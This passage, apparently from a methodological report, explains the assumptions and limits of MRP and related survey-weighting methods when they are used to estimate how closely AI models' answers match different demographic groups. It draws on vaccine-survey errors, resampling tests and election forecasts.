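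Shrinkage reduces this bias but can introduce one in the other direction. If the regression correctly predicts an even split, and groups typically differ from their predictions by 5 points, the average distance across the draws falls from 13 points to about 4. If the group really answers yes 65% of the time but the regression still predicts 50%, the true distance is 15 points, but the average across the draws is only about 4.5. These two groups would be almost impossible to tell apart, although the AI model matches the first perfectly and misses the second by 15 points.

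The correction formula of Rennard and Xypolopoulos does not apply directly, because it assumes that the human percentages come straight from a sample. An evaluator can instead measure the bias by inventing groups with known true answers, simulating their ratings with the same numbers of raters and prompts as in the real study, and running the whole procedure on those ratings. Some invented groups should match the AI model exactly, to show how large a distance noise alone can produce. Others should differ substantially from both the AI model and the regression's predictions, to show how much of a real difference the procedure would hide.

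## What the methods assume

Simulated ratings can show whether an MRP calculation works for raters who behave as the evaluator expects, but not whether real raters behave that way. MRP and small-area estimation depend on assumptions about who takes part, how large each cell is, how groups differ and how people understand the questions. An evaluator can check some of these assumptions with the ratings themselves, but checking the most important one requires information from outside the evaluation.

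### Raters resemble the rest of their cell

Poststratification corrects for differences between cells, so it needs ignorable selection within them. Formally, for everyone in cell *j*,

$$\Pr(R_i = 1 \mid y_i,\ \text{cell } j) = \Pr(R_i = 1 \mid \text{cell } j)$$

Here *R* is 1 if person *i* takes part and 0 otherwise, and *y* is the answer the person gives or would have given. Within a cell, people who agree with the AI model must be as likely to take part as people who disagree.

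This assumption would fail if people who like chatbots were more willing to sign up for paid work judging them. The raters in a cell such as women over 65 without a degree might then be the few who are comfortable with new technology. The risk is greatest with opt-in panels, whose members signed up to answer surveys or do tasks. Most raters come from these panels.

An identity from Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, gives the exact error that selection causes in a raw average:

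$$\bar y_{\text{sample}} - \bar y_{\text{population}} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

The first term, *ρ*, is the correlation between taking part and the answer across the whole population. The fraction of the population sampled is *f*, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the answer, which is 0.5 for an evenly split yes-or-no question. For a sample of 20,000 people from a population of 250 million, *f* is 0.00008 and the square root is about 112. A correlation of 0.001 then produces an error of 0.001 × 112 × 0.5, or 5.6 percentage points, which is about the typical error of a random sample of 80 people.

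A correlation of 0.001 is substantial when so few people take part. In this example, it means that 89 of every million people who would answer yes take part, compared with 71 of every million who would answer no. If the developer recruits 200,000 people in the same way, and those who would answer yes are still 25% more likely to join, the correlation rises with the sampled fraction and the error stays at 5.6 points. But the usual margin of error shrinks from 0.7 points to 0.2, which makes the wrong answer look more certain.

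Weighting removes only the part of the correlation that comes from differences between cells. The correlation within cells remains, and shrinkage can make it harder to notice. Suppose that 60% of every cell agrees with the AI model, and that people who agree are 25% more likely to take part. The expected match rate among participants is then about 65% in every cell. Because this rate is the same across cells, MRP will report about 65% for each, with narrow intervals.

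### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Researchers had a rare chance to measure such errors during the US vaccination campaign, because official records showed how many adults had received a first dose. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the records with three online surveys. One recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 respondents per round, and an Axios-Ipsos poll had about 1,000.

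By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccine uptake by 17 points and Household Pulse by 14, while the small Axios-Ipsos poll overestimated it by about 4. The Axios-Ipsos poll's 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people.

Better weighting would have fixed only part of this. The Facebook survey's weights ignored education and ethnicity, and its sample contained too many graduates and white adults. But Household Pulse weighted by both, in combination with age, sex and state, and still overestimated uptake by more than 10 points in late May. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos poll using only age and gender, the main variables in the Facebook survey's weights. This added just 1 point of error, and the poll then overestimated uptake by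 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at the time. Most of the difference between the two therefore came from recruitment.

In March, the two large surveys' rankings of states by uptake also matched the official ranking poorly (rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.26). The correlations rose to 0.78 and 0.74 by May, even as the overall errors grew. An AI evaluator therefore can't assume that selection bias will cancel out in comparisons between groups.

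The overall errors had been only a few points in January. Bradley and colleagues point out that the errors could have grown without any change in who responds, because vaccination depended more on personal choice as more people became eligible, and that choice may be more closely related to willingness to answer surveys. Similarly, a panel of raters could be nearly unbiased on replies about cooking but badly biased on replies about the risks of AI.

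Small surveys aren't always more accurate. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the official figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found a median error of 9.8 points across 34 surveys of vaccination among people aged 18 to 59, and most of the inaccurate surveys overestimated vaccination. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that an online survey in India with a median of 25,000 respondents was 37 points too high on average, compared with 14 for a survey of 2,700.

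### Whether the ratings can reveal selection bias

A better regression does little to help when people's answers affect whether they take part in the poll. Cerina and Duch (2023) simulated this problem in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, using 150 populations of a million people who chose among three options. Compared with random sampling, this selection added about 9 points of bias to the MRP estimates, and the 90% intervals contained the true value about 45 percentage points less often. More elaborate priors made almost no difference.

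Cerina and Duch then adjusted the regression's intercept for how over-represented each choice was in the sample, which cut the extra bias to 1.5 points. This correction requires knowing the share of the whole population that makes each choice, which they took from national polling averages in their study of the 2020 US election. An AI evaluator could use it only if a random sample had already measured agreement among the public as a whole and only the smaller groups remained to be estimated.

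Kawano and colleagues note that nobody can identify the correlation in Meng's identity from a non-random sample without further information or assumptions. If 65% of raters agree with the AI model, the true figure could be 65% with no selection or 60% with the selection described above, and the ratings would be the same in both cases.

An evaluator can ask the raters extra questions that official records can answer, such as whether they voted. A large difference between the raters' answers and the records shows that the sample is unrepresentative, but a small difference is weaker evidence that it is representative, because the raters may be typical in their voting but not in their opinion of chatbots.

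### The size of every cell is known

Poststratification needs each cell's share of the population:

$$\pi_j = \frac{N_j}{\sum_k N_k}$$

These shares are often unavailable, even for characteristics that a census records. *Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) explains that privacy rules usually limit official tables for small areas to a few characteristics at a time. A developer who wants to represent a chatbot's users, rather than a country's adults, may not even have separate totals for age or education.

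Analysts can build a synthetic table when they know the total for each characteristic but not for combinations of characteristics. Suppose that 40% of a group are graduates and 50% are Democrats, but the share who are both is unknown. The simplest method assumes that education and party are unrelated, so it estimates this share as 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%.

Another method, called raking, starts from a survey that records both education and party. It scales the survey's table to match the known education totals, then the party totals, and repeats this until both match. If half the survey's respondents are graduates, half are Democrats and 30% are both, raking estimates that about 25% of the group are both. The method assumes that education and party are related in the group as they are in the survey. Local samples are often too small, so analysts have to use a national survey and assume the relationship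 is the same everywhere.

The effect on the final estimate depends on how the cells differ. Suppose these are the match rates with an AI model:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 90% | 50% |
| Non-graduates | 80% | 60% |

The group's overall match rate is 70% if education and party are unrelated, and 71% with raking. But the known totals allow any share of Democratic graduates from zero to 40%, so the match rate could be anywhere from 66% to 74%.

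Marbach's method finds this range for tables of any size. It uses linear programming to search all the sets of cell shares that fit the published totals for those with the lowest and highest average:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \text{and}\ \max_{\pi}\ \sum_j \pi_j\,\hat\theta_j \quad \text{subject to the published totals and } \pi_j \ge 0$$

The analyst does this for each posterior draw, then averages the lower limits and the upper limits separately. These bounds require no assumption about the missing combinations, but they take the regression's predictions as given, so sampling error adds further uncertainty.

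Marbach first applied the method to four Swiss referendums in 26 cantons. The census gave the combinations of age, gender and education, while election results gave each party's share. The bounds were 1.6 percentage points wide on average, but widened to 4.6 points when the regression let the effect of party vary with gender, education and age. The missing combinations matter more when the effect varies. In the example above, the totals alone would determine the overall match rate if party made the same 20-point difference among graduates and non-graduates.

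The party totals were also worth using. In three of the four referendums, every set of estimates within the bounds was more accurate than ordinary MRP that weighted only by the census characteristics.

The second application estimated support for same-sex marriage in 174 US state senate districts, where data were missing on how age combined with ethnicity, gender and education. Marbach calls these bounds narrow and reports how they affect accuracy rather than their average width. The typical error against referendum results ranged from about 10.5 to 12.6 points, depending on which values within the bounds an analyst chose. Ordinary MRP without age had a typical error of 11.4 points, so adding age brought no clear benefit. An earlier study had reported that a synthetic table with age improved these estimates, but Marbach traced the improvement to a coding error.

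Ratings can't be used to check whether the cell counts are right, but the bounds show how much wrong counts could change the estimate. An evaluator who finds a range of 2 points can use a synthetic table with little risk, but if the range is 15 points, the estimate depends mostly on the method used to fill in the missing counts.

### The regression captures the real differences

Shrinkage treats the differences that the regression fails to predict as random draws from a shared distribution. Statisticians express this by saying that groups are exchangeable given the predictors. If *v* is the gap between a group's true match rate and its predicted one, the probability of any set of gaps must stay the same when the groups swap places:

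$$p(v_1, v_2, \dots, v_m) = p(v_{s(1)}, v_{s(2)}, \dots, v_{s(m)})\quad\text{for every reordering } s$$

Once the evaluator has taken the predictors into account, there should be no reason to expect one group to differ more than another, or in a particular direction. Suppose one group in an evaluation of an English-language chatbot consists mainly of people who learned English as adults. The evaluator has good reason to expect unusual answers from this group. But if the regression has no predictor for language, it will pull the group's estimate towards the others, as it would any other group's.

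Leaving out an interaction causes a similar error. Suppose that 80% of younger men, younger women and older men agree with an AI model, but only 50% of older women do. The evaluation has 100 raters from each of the first three cells and ten older women. A linear regression with separate effects for age and gender, but no interaction, would give these estimates on average:

| | Raters | True match rate | Estimate |
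|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 100 | 80% | 82% |
| Younger women | 100 | 80% | 78% |
| Older men | 100 | 80% | 78% |
| Older women | 10 | 50% | 73% |

The regression fits the large cells well by fitting the small one poorly, so it misses most of the problem among older women. With 100 raters in every cell, it would have estimated 57.5% for this group. If the four cells are equally large in the population, the overall estimate is also about 5 points too high. Recruiting ten times as many raters in the same proportions would leave these errors unchanged.

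The evaluator can use the ratings to check this by comparing the regression's prediction for each cell with the raters' actual answers. This test is impossible for cells without raters and weak for small ones. If five of the ten older women agree when the regression predicts 73%, the gap is 23 points, but chance alone typically produces a gap of 14. The evaluator can learn more by testing for a pattern across many cells, such as whether predictions are too high for older women across all ethnicities and levels of education.

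### Questions mean the same thing to every group

The methods also assume that people with the same opinion give the same answer, whichever group they belong to. If *η* is a person's actual opinion, then

$$\Pr(y_i \mid \eta_i,\ \text{group}) = \Pr(y_i \mid \eta_i)$$

In an AI evaluation, some raters might take "harmful" to mean dangerous while others take it to mean offensive. A translated question can be stronger or weaker than the original, and members of one group may avoid the ends of a rating scale more than members of another. Suppose that 70% of each of two groups find a reply objectionable, but in one group a fifth of those people think "harmful" is too strong a word for it. Then 70% of one group and 56% of the other will call the reply harmful, and an evaluator will see a 14-point difference of opinion that doesn't exist.

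A regression with interactions between group and prompt will estimate the 14-point gap accurately, but it can't separate a difference in opinion from a difference in interpretation. Without the interactions, the regression shares information between the groups as if their answers meant the same thing.

Even a comparison with official figures may not separate this problem from biased selection. Bradley and colleagues calculated the correlation in Meng's identity from each survey's total error, which includes any effect of question wording. They caution that the result then measures data quality in general rather than strictly the correlation between taking part and the answer. Two of the three surveys asked respondents directly whether they had received a vaccine, while the Axios-Ipsos poll asked whether they knew anyone who had, with themselves as a possible answer.

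An evaluator can't tell from answers to a single question whether two groups understand it differently. They can check by giving random halves of each group different wordings, or by asking some raters to explain their answers. If a new wording changes the gap between the groups by 14 points, at least part of the original gap came from the wording.

### Every kind of person can take part

MRP can make a prediction for a cell that has no raters, but it should be possible for someone from that cell to take part. This condition is called overlap:

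$$N_j > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(R = 1 \mid \text{cell } j) > 0$$

Cells that recruitment could never have reached are a bigger concern than cells that are empty by chance. Online evaluations exclude people without internet access, and those conducted in English exclude people who don't read it. MRP must then assume that the effects estimated from participants also apply to people who couldn't have taken part. The intervals for these cells will usually be wider, but they account only for the kinds of difference included in the regression.

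The vaccine surveys show how missing part of the population can affect an estimate. Household Pulse could contact only the roughly 81% of households for which the Census Bureau had a mobile number or email address. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none. One round of its poll included just 21 such people, yet leaving them out raised the estimate of vaccine uptake by half a percentage point and made it less accurate.

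Overlap is the easiest assumption to check, as long as the evaluator has recorded the relevant characteristic. For example, a table of raters per cell shows whether anyone over 80 took part, but the evaluator has to ask about internet use to find out whether all the raters over 80 use the internet daily.

### Tracing whose answers drive an estimate

A conventional weighted estimate is easy to inspect because every respondent has a visible weight. MRP has no such list when it uses logistic regression. Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, supply one by calculating how much the final estimate would change if a single respondent's answer changed slightly:

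$$w_i = n\,\frac{\partial \hat\mu}{\partial y_i} = n\,\text{Cov}(\eta_i,\ \mu)$$

Here *n* is the number of respondents, *μ̂* is the MRP estimate, and *η* now means the log-odds predicted for respondent *i*. Each posterior draw gives a value for *η* and for the population average *μ*, and the covariance is computed across the draws. If the two tend to rise and fall together, that person's answer has a large influence on the estimate. The analyst already has the draws, so the regression doesn't need to be fitted again.

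Adding up the weights in a group shows how much the group contributes to the estimate. If they sum to a fifth of *n*, a small rise in agreement within the group would raise the estimate by about a fifth as much. An evaluator could use this to see how much an estimate for Hispanic women over 80 depends on the six who took part rather than on everyone else.

Giordano and colleagues tried this on the national poll data about same-sex marriage that Kastellec and colleagues had used. For California, MRP estimated support at 46%. Raking, which here weighted the respondents themselves, gave 35%, close to the raw national average of 33%. California's own respondents had much more influence on the MRP estimate, partly because the regression included state as a variable and the raking weights didn't.

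Many other states had negative weights, meaning that higher support among their respondents would have lowered the estimate for California. The largest negative weights were in the Midwest. When the target was Missouri, California and Pennsylvania were among the states with negative weights. One likely reason is that the regression uses contrasts between states. If support rose in conservative states, the estimated effect of a state's politics would shrink, which would lower the predicted support in a liberal state like California.

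The weights also make it possible to check balance by comparing the weighted sample with the population. In the California example, MRP left several age and education groups further from their population shares than they were before any correction. The MRP estimate also had nearly three times the standard deviation of the raking estimate over repeated samples.

However, poor balance doesn't prove that an estimate is wrong. A second example used a Twitter survey of 4,364 women married to men, 46% of whom had kept their surname. The estimate for the US population was 29% with MRP and 26% with raking. The MRP weights left a clear imbalance in one combination of education and decade of marriage, and women in that group were more likely to have kept their names. Yet the regression's predictions for them were right on average, and adding the missing interaction barely changed the estimate.

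Giordano and colleagues therefore treat the weights as a way to explore a model, not test it. In a linear regression with fixed priors, the weights don't depend on the answers, so they can't show whether the regression predicts those answers well. A logistic regression can also show imbalance even when it is correct. The weights describe the effect of small changes in the answers. When the researchers made larger changes, the weights predicted the effect well for the surname survey but poorly for the one on same-sex marriage.

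### Comparing methods under biased recruitment

Kawano and colleagues tested how small-area methods perform when the assumption of ignorable selection fails. They treated 1,475,631 Californian records from the American Community Survey as a complete population and estimated the share of people with public health coverage in each of 281 areas. The true share was 60.3% overall.

In each of 100 repetitions, the researchers drew a random sample of about 7,300 people, or 26 per area, and a biased sample of about 74,000. The chance of entering the biased sample depended mainly on income, which is closely related to public health coverage. The estimation methods could use age, ethnicity and sex, but not income. They set the bias to 3, 6 or 19 points to match the best, average and worst errors the Pew Research Center had found in opt-in surveys.

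The table gives the typical error of selected methods in percentage points and, in brackets, the share of their 95% intervals that contained the true value.

| Data and method | Low bias | Average bias | Severe bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, direct estimates | 13.5 (91%) | 13.5 (91%) | 13.5 (91%) |
| Random sample, multilevel regression | 5.7 (95%) | 5.7 (95%) | 5.7 (95%) |
| Biased sample, MRP | 3.5 (77%) | 5.5 (32%) | 17.5 (0%) |
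| Both samples, weights based on demographics | 3.3 (81%) | 5.4 (44%) | 16.8 (0%) |
| Both samples, weights based on demographics and answers | 2.2 (95%) | 2.4 (94%) | 4.0 (77%) |
| Both samples, adaptive prior | 3.3 (90%) | 5.0 (80%) | 5.7 (95%) |

The MRP version in the table also estimates how likely people in each cell are to take part and uses that as a predictor. With average bias, it was about as accurate as a multilevel regression on a random sample a tenth the size, but only a third of its intervals contained the true value. With severe bias, almost none did, and the estimates were less accurate than the direct estimates from 26 people per area. An evaluator with only an opt-in panel might get useful estimates from MRP, but the intervals would be unreliable.

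The most accurate method estimated how a person's chance of being in the biased sample depended on their answers as well as their demographics, then combined that sample with the random one. This addresses the failure of ignorable selection, but it works only if the random sample has answered the same question. To use it in an AI evaluation, researchers would have to pay a smaller random sample of people to judge some of the same replies as the opt-in raters.

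The adaptive prior compares the regression effects estimated from the two samples and gives the biased sample less influence the more they disagree. It was less accurate than the best method but much safer than MRP on the biased sample alone. With severe bias, it gave almost the same results as using only the random sample. Its intervals were least reliable with average bias, when the disagreement was too small for the method to discard the biased data.

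The simulation covers one outcome in one state, and selection into the opt-in sample depended on a single strong cause that the methods had no data on. The methods could rank differently on other outcomes. The random sample was also larger than many entire AI evaluations, and a smaller one would give a less reliable estimate of how the opt-in raters differ from everyone else.

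## Tests on large surveys where the answer is known

Political scientists have tested MRP on real opinions by treating a very large survey as if it were the whole population. Suppose 30,000 people have answered a question. The researchers average the answers in each state and treat these averages as the truth. They then draw 1,500 of the respondents at random, estimate opinion in every state from those 1,500 alone, and compare the estimates with the truth. They repeat this hundreds of times to see how much the result depends on which respondents are drawn.

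Most of these tests report the correlation between estimated and true opinion across the states. A correlation near 1 means the estimates rank the states almost correctly, while a correlation near 0 means they give almost no information about which states differ from the rest. Political scientists care about the ranking because they often want to know whether states with more support for a policy are more likely to adopt it. AI evaluators similarly need a ranking when they want to find out which groups a model serves worst.

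### Early results

Lax and Phillips (2009), in *How Should We Estimate Public Opinion in The States?*, compared MRP with direct estimates, using more than 100 surveys on gay rights and data from the 1988 presidential election. Both methods worked well with very large samples. As the samples shrank, the direct estimates became much less accurate, while MRP lost little accuracy. They concluded that a national sample of about 1,400 people could give "respectable estimates" of state opinion, and suggested that researchers could also use MRP for school districts and other subsets of the population.

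Warshaw and Rodden extended the test to congressional districts in *How Should We Measure District-Level Public Opinion on Individual Issues?* (2012). In the 2010 working paper, *How Should We Measure District-Level Public Opinion?*, they combined three surveys with more than 100,000 respondents in total and studied six issues. They used about three quarters of the answers to calculate true opinion in 436 districts, then drew samples of 2,500 to 30,000 people from the rest.

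A sample of 2,500 has only about six people per district, but MRP's average error on same-sex marriage was still smaller with 2,500 people than that of the direct estimates with 30,000. MRP's estimates had a correlation of at least 0.75 with true opinion at every sample size. They were closer to the truth than the direct estimates in 81% of single-district comparisons with the smallest samples and 57% with the largest. In districts with more than 120 respondents, the two methods were about equally accurate.

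Warshaw and Rodden also tested which parts of the regression improved the estimates. With samples of 5,000, a regression that used only race, gender and education was generally more accurate than the direct estimates. A regression that instead used facts about districts and states, such as average income and the share of evangelical Protestants and Mormons, was substantially better on every issue. Adding the demographics back improved the estimates only modestly on most issues.

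A single group-level predictor could be almost as useful as MRP. A district's presidential vote generally had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 with its opinion on an issue. MRP did better than the presidential vote on four of the six issues at every sample size, but the vote did slightly better on the minimum wage and social security in the smaller samples. Evaluators should therefore compare MRP with the best simple predictor they have, as well as with direct estimates.

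### The test on 89 questions

These studies covered only a few opinions. Buttice and Highton ran the test on 89 policy questions from two large academic survey series, on subjects from taxes and health care to immigration and the Iraq war. At least 25,000 people had answered each question. For each question, Buttice and Highton drew 200 samples of 1,500 people and applied MRP using people's age, education, gender and ethnicity, along with their state's Republican share of the presidential vote and its share of religious conservatives. In a sample of this size, 25 states would typically have fewer than 20 respondents each.

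The results were much less consistent than the earlier ones. The median correlation between MRP estimates and true state opinion was 0.56, and the averages for individual questions ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. In 35% of the samples, the correlation was below 0.50. The correlation also varied more by chance from sample to sample on the questions where MRP did worst, with a standard deviation of 0.16 for the third of questions with the lowest average correlations, compared with 0.07 for the third with the highest.

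Buttice and Highton also divided MRP's average error by the standard deviation of true opinion across the states. This ratio was above 0.75 for nearly half the questions. Giving every state the same average estimate would produce a ratio of about 0.8 if state opinion is normally distributed, so on many questions MRP was little or no better than assuming that all states are alike.

Much of the error was systematic. When Buttice and Highton averaged the estimates over all 200 samples, the average for a typical state was still about half a standard deviation from the true value. If shrinkage pulls a state's estimate in the wrong direction in one sample, it will usually do the same in the next.

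Direct estimates tended to be even worse on the questions where MRP did badly, so these results are no reason to go back to them. Increasing the sample size to 3,000 brought hardly any improvement, but increasing it to 10,000 raised the average correlation from 0.58 to 0.75.

### Why performance varied

MRP did well when the state-level predictors closely matched true opinion, and when differences between states were large compared with differences among people within each state. How well age, education, gender and ethnicity predicted individual answers made little difference. Together, these three factors explained 92% of the variation in average correlation from question to question.

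Many states have so few respondents that shrinkage makes their estimates depend mostly on the state-level predictors, so the accuracy of those estimates depends mostly on how good the predictors are.

This also explains why the early tests looked promising. On 13 questions about abortion, gay rights and stem cell research, the average correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.51 on the other questions. Past vote and religious conservatism predict opinion on these subjects well, and the states differ more on them. Buttice and Highton point out that Warshaw and Rodden's correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.81 across six issues and were highest on the same three subjects.

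On the real questions, strong predictors often coincided with large differences between states. To separate the two, Buttice and Highton simulated populations of 100,000 people who were evenly split on a policy. They set each factor to a low or high value based on the 89 questions and drew 500 samples of 1,500 people in each condition. In the table, the standard deviation of state opinion is about 2 percentage points for "small" differences and about 10 for "large" ones. Multiplying Buttice and Highton's standardised errors by these figures gives the approximate errors in points.

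| State-level predictors | Differences between states | Correlation with truth | Average error | 90% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Small | 0.17 | 2 points | 85% |
| Weak | Large | 0.61 | 6 points | 80% |
| Strong | Small | 0.66 | 1.5 points | 91% |
| Strong | Large | 0.87 | 4 points | 79% |

The lowest correlation comes with an error of only 2 points. When states hardly differ, every estimate is close to the truth, but the ranking of the states is mostly noise. The same could easily happen with agreement scores for AI models, which differed little between ideological groups in the original OpinionQA study. MRP might then estimate each group's score fairly accurately without identifying the group that the model represents worst.

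The intervals were also unreliable for individual states. With strong predictors and large differences, coverage was between 85% and 95% in only 28% of the states. In the rest, the intervals were clearly too narrow or too wide.

A researcher with only one sample can't easily tell which of these situations applies. Buttice and Highton tried to estimate the strength of the state-level predictors from a single sample, but sampling error adds differences between states that no predictor can explain. They recommend that researchers give a theoretical argument for why their predictors should be closely related to the opinion in question. Checking how well the regression predicts individual answers may not show which situation applies either. *Model validation for aggregate inferences in out-of-sample prediction* (2023) cites evidence that the model that best predicts individual answers may not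 give the best population estimates.

AI evaluators have a further difficulty, because ethnic or religious groups have no obvious equivalent of a state's past vote. One possible substitute is a group's agreement score in an earlier, larger evaluation of a similar model.

### The dispute over the results

In *Mister P*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, Lax, Phillips and Ghitza (2013) agreed that MRP needs a good state-level predictor and that researchers should not run it blindly. But they argued that Buttice and Highton had made MRP's performance look worse and more variable than it is.

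Lax and Phillips objected mainly that the "true" opinions were themselves noisy estimates. On one abortion question, for example, the full survey had only 95 respondents from Vermont, which gives a standard error of about 5 points. Even a perfect method would not correlate perfectly with such estimates. Lax and Phillips estimated that the correlations with actual state opinion were about a third higher than Buttice and Highton had reported, which would raise the median from 0.56 to about 0.75.

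That correction may be too large. Lax and Phillips reported that the reliability of the "true" values in a similar survey from 2010 averaged about 0.8, where 1 means no noise. The standard formula divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability, which would raise 0.56 only to 0.63. An increase of a third would require a reliability of about 0.56. Reliability ranged from about 0.3 to 0.9 across questions, so only some were noisy enough to justify that increase.

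Ghitza reanalysed the data by applying MRP to the full surveys to calculate true opinion, using census counts for the poststratification. The average correlations were about 40% higher than in the original study. Using MRP this way reduces the noise in the "true" values but makes them depend on the same kind of regression as the estimates. If the predictors are misleading about a small state, both figures may be wrong in the same direction, and the test will still show agreement. Ghitza argued that the effect is at worst like weighting the responses, because the regression includes a separate term for each state. This argument is more convincing for states with thousands of respondents than for those with a few dozen.

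Esarey (2013) reproduced part of Buttice and Highton's answer in *Being Careful with Multilevel Regression with Poststratification*. They argued that even if their own results were worthless, a researcher with one sample of 1,500 people would have no way to check the MRP estimates, and that earlier studies had tested too few opinions to justify trusting such estimates without a check.

Buttice and Highton's simulations support their main conclusion, because the average correlation still ranged from 0.17 to 0.87 even though the true opinions and population counts were known exactly. Noise in the surveys may have made the weakest predictors look weaker than they were, but it can't explain why MRP performs so differently under different conditions.

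The two sides also disagreed less than the dispute suggests. Lax and Phillips expected a correlation of about 0.6 in small samples before any correction for noise, even when researchers follow their advice, and a median error of about 2.7 points. They considered interactions between demographic characteristics unnecessary for estimates of whole states. Ghitza added that interactions can be much more important for subgroups within states, which are closer to the intersectional groups that AI evaluators study.

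Later researchers have used larger surveys as the truth. *Multivariate MRP* (2025) describes a test with pooled data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey. The median combination of state and party had about 750 respondents, enough to reduce the standard error to about 2 points.

Researchers also often use the 89 questions to test new methods. In 2019, Bisbee reported that replacing MRP's multilevel regression with Bayesian additive regression trees, a machine-learning method, reduced the average error by about 20% to 30%. But Goplerud and Bisbee (2022), in *BARP*, explained that a coding error had added noise to the MRP estimates. The corrected improvement was about 4.5% with samples of 1,500 and 1% with larger ones. Goplerud (2023), in *Re-Evaluating Machine Learning for MRP*, found that a multilevel regression with many interactions could nearly match or outperform the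 machine-learning methods. On these questions, a more flexible regression has helped much less than better predictors or a larger sample.

### MRP and raking on opt-in samples

All these tests drew their small samples at random, whereas most AI raters come from opt-in panels. Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* tested MRP on opt-in samples from three companies and compared it with raking, which adjusts respondents' weights until the sample's totals for each characteristic match the population's.

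The researchers had benchmark figures for 24 outcomes and chose the four that had the largest errors before weighting: voting in 2012, voting in 2014, volunteering and using a tablet. Both methods adjusted for demographics, party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity. No official source records all these characteristics together, so the researchers estimated the cell sizes from a synthetic population built from several surveys.

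For the US as a whole, MRP and raking removed the same amount of bias. The results for smaller groups were mixed. MRP removed 12 points more bias than raking from the estimate of Hispanic turnout in 2012, 11 points more for 2014, and 6 points more from the estimates of Hispanic tablet use and volunteering. MRP was also more accurate for college graduates, but raking was more accurate for white adults and for people with a high-school education or less. These figures come from one of the three samples, and the other two gave similar results.

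The difference for Hispanic turnout came mainly from voter registration. Before weighting, the share of registered voters was 17 points too high in the whole sample but 36 points too high among Hispanic respondents. Raking corrected the overall share but not the share within each ethnic group, so the share among Hispanics remained 14 points too high. MRP weighted registered and unregistered Hispanics by their numbers in the population, which removed the imbalance.

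The same thing could happen in an AI evaluation. Suppose half of every ethnic group uses chatbots daily, but 67% of all raters and 86% of Hispanic raters do. Raking on the overall share would give each daily user about half the weight of each other rater. If Hispanic raters are a small part of the sample, daily users would still make up about 75% of the weighted Hispanic group.

Raking can also correct this imbalance. When the Pew researchers adjusted voter registration within each ethnic group, raking's estimate of Hispanic turnout came much closer to MRP's, though it was still a few points too high. An evaluator who knows which combination of characteristics is unbalanced can therefore get much of MRP's benefit by raking on that combination. But weighting on many combinations usually makes estimates less precise, and MRP limits this loss of precision. The 95% interval for Hispanic turnout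 was about ±4 points with MRP and ±7 with raking, while the national intervals were the same for both methods.

MRP also takes more work because it needs a separate regression for every question, whereas raking produces one set of weights for the whole survey. For national estimates, the choice of adjustment variables affected accuracy more than the choice of method.

### What resampling cannot show

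The Pew researchers could measure the bias in their samples because they had benchmark figures from other sources. Tests that draw small samples from one large survey can't detect that survey's bias, because every sample shares it.

If a large survey puts a group's agreement with an AI model at 65% when the true figure is 60%, a method that estimates 65% gets a perfect score, while one that correctly estimates 60% appears to be 5 points off.

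The design also guarantees that several of MRP's assumptions hold. Because the small sample is drawn at random from the large one, selection within each cell does not depend on people's answers. Buttice and Highton also took their population counts from the full survey, so the cell sizes were exactly right for the population they had defined. Everyone in that population had already agreed to answer, so the test could not include the kinds of people the survey never reached.

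Warshaw and Rodden checked their survey estimates of opposition to same-sex marriage against the results of votes on banning it in five states. MRP's average error was 5.6 points for congressional districts and 6.6 points for the smaller state senate districts, compared with 6.8 and 10.2 points for the direct estimates. MRP was therefore also more accurate when checked against data from outside the survey, although the errors may also reflect differences between voters and other adults, and between the survey question and the ballot measure.

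Comparisons with outside figures can be unreliable when the figures and the survey come from different years. *Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) vs. survey sample weighting* discusses an Australian study in which MRP overestimated working hours, compared with the census, by about 2 hours nationally and up to 4 hours in the smaller states. MRP was still more accurate than conventional weighting in most cases. But the census dated from 2011 and the survey from 2013 and 2014, so some of the apparent error may have been a real change in working hours.

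An AI developer with 20,000 raters could run a resampling test by drawing samples of 2,000 and checking how well MRP recovers each group's score in the full pool. This would show how much accuracy the smaller sample loses and which predictors help. But if the pool contains too many chatbot enthusiasts, the samples will too, and MRP could reproduce the pool's scores almost perfectly while overstating agreement among the public.

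## How the methods have fared in elections

Election results can reveal selection bias that tests on large surveys can miss, because the official count includes people who never answer surveys.

Elections are harder than most AI evaluations in that pollsters have to predict who will vote, and some people change their minds after answering. Researchers can check estimates for states and constituencies against official results, but because the ballot is secret, they can check estimates for women or graduates only against other surveys.

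The best-known failure is the Literary Digest magazine's poll on the 1936 US presidential election. According to History Matters, a history website, the magazine used more than two million returned postcards to predict that Alf Landon would win 57% of the vote, but Franklin Roosevelt won every state except two. Lohr and Brick (2017) note in *Roosevelt Predicted to Win* that the magazine took names from telephone directories and car registration lists, and that only 24% of the people it contacted replied.

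### The Xbox study

MRP's most striking success came with a sample that looked just as unpromising. For *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues spent the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election asking users of Microsoft's Xbox games console how they would vote. Men made up 93% of the 345,858 people who answered but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of those who answered but 19% of voters. The unadjusted answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

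The researchers' regression used sex, ethnicity, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008, which together define 176,256 cells. They took the cell sizes from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008. On the day before the election, their estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 points from the result. The median error across the 50 states and Washington, D.C. was 1.8 points.

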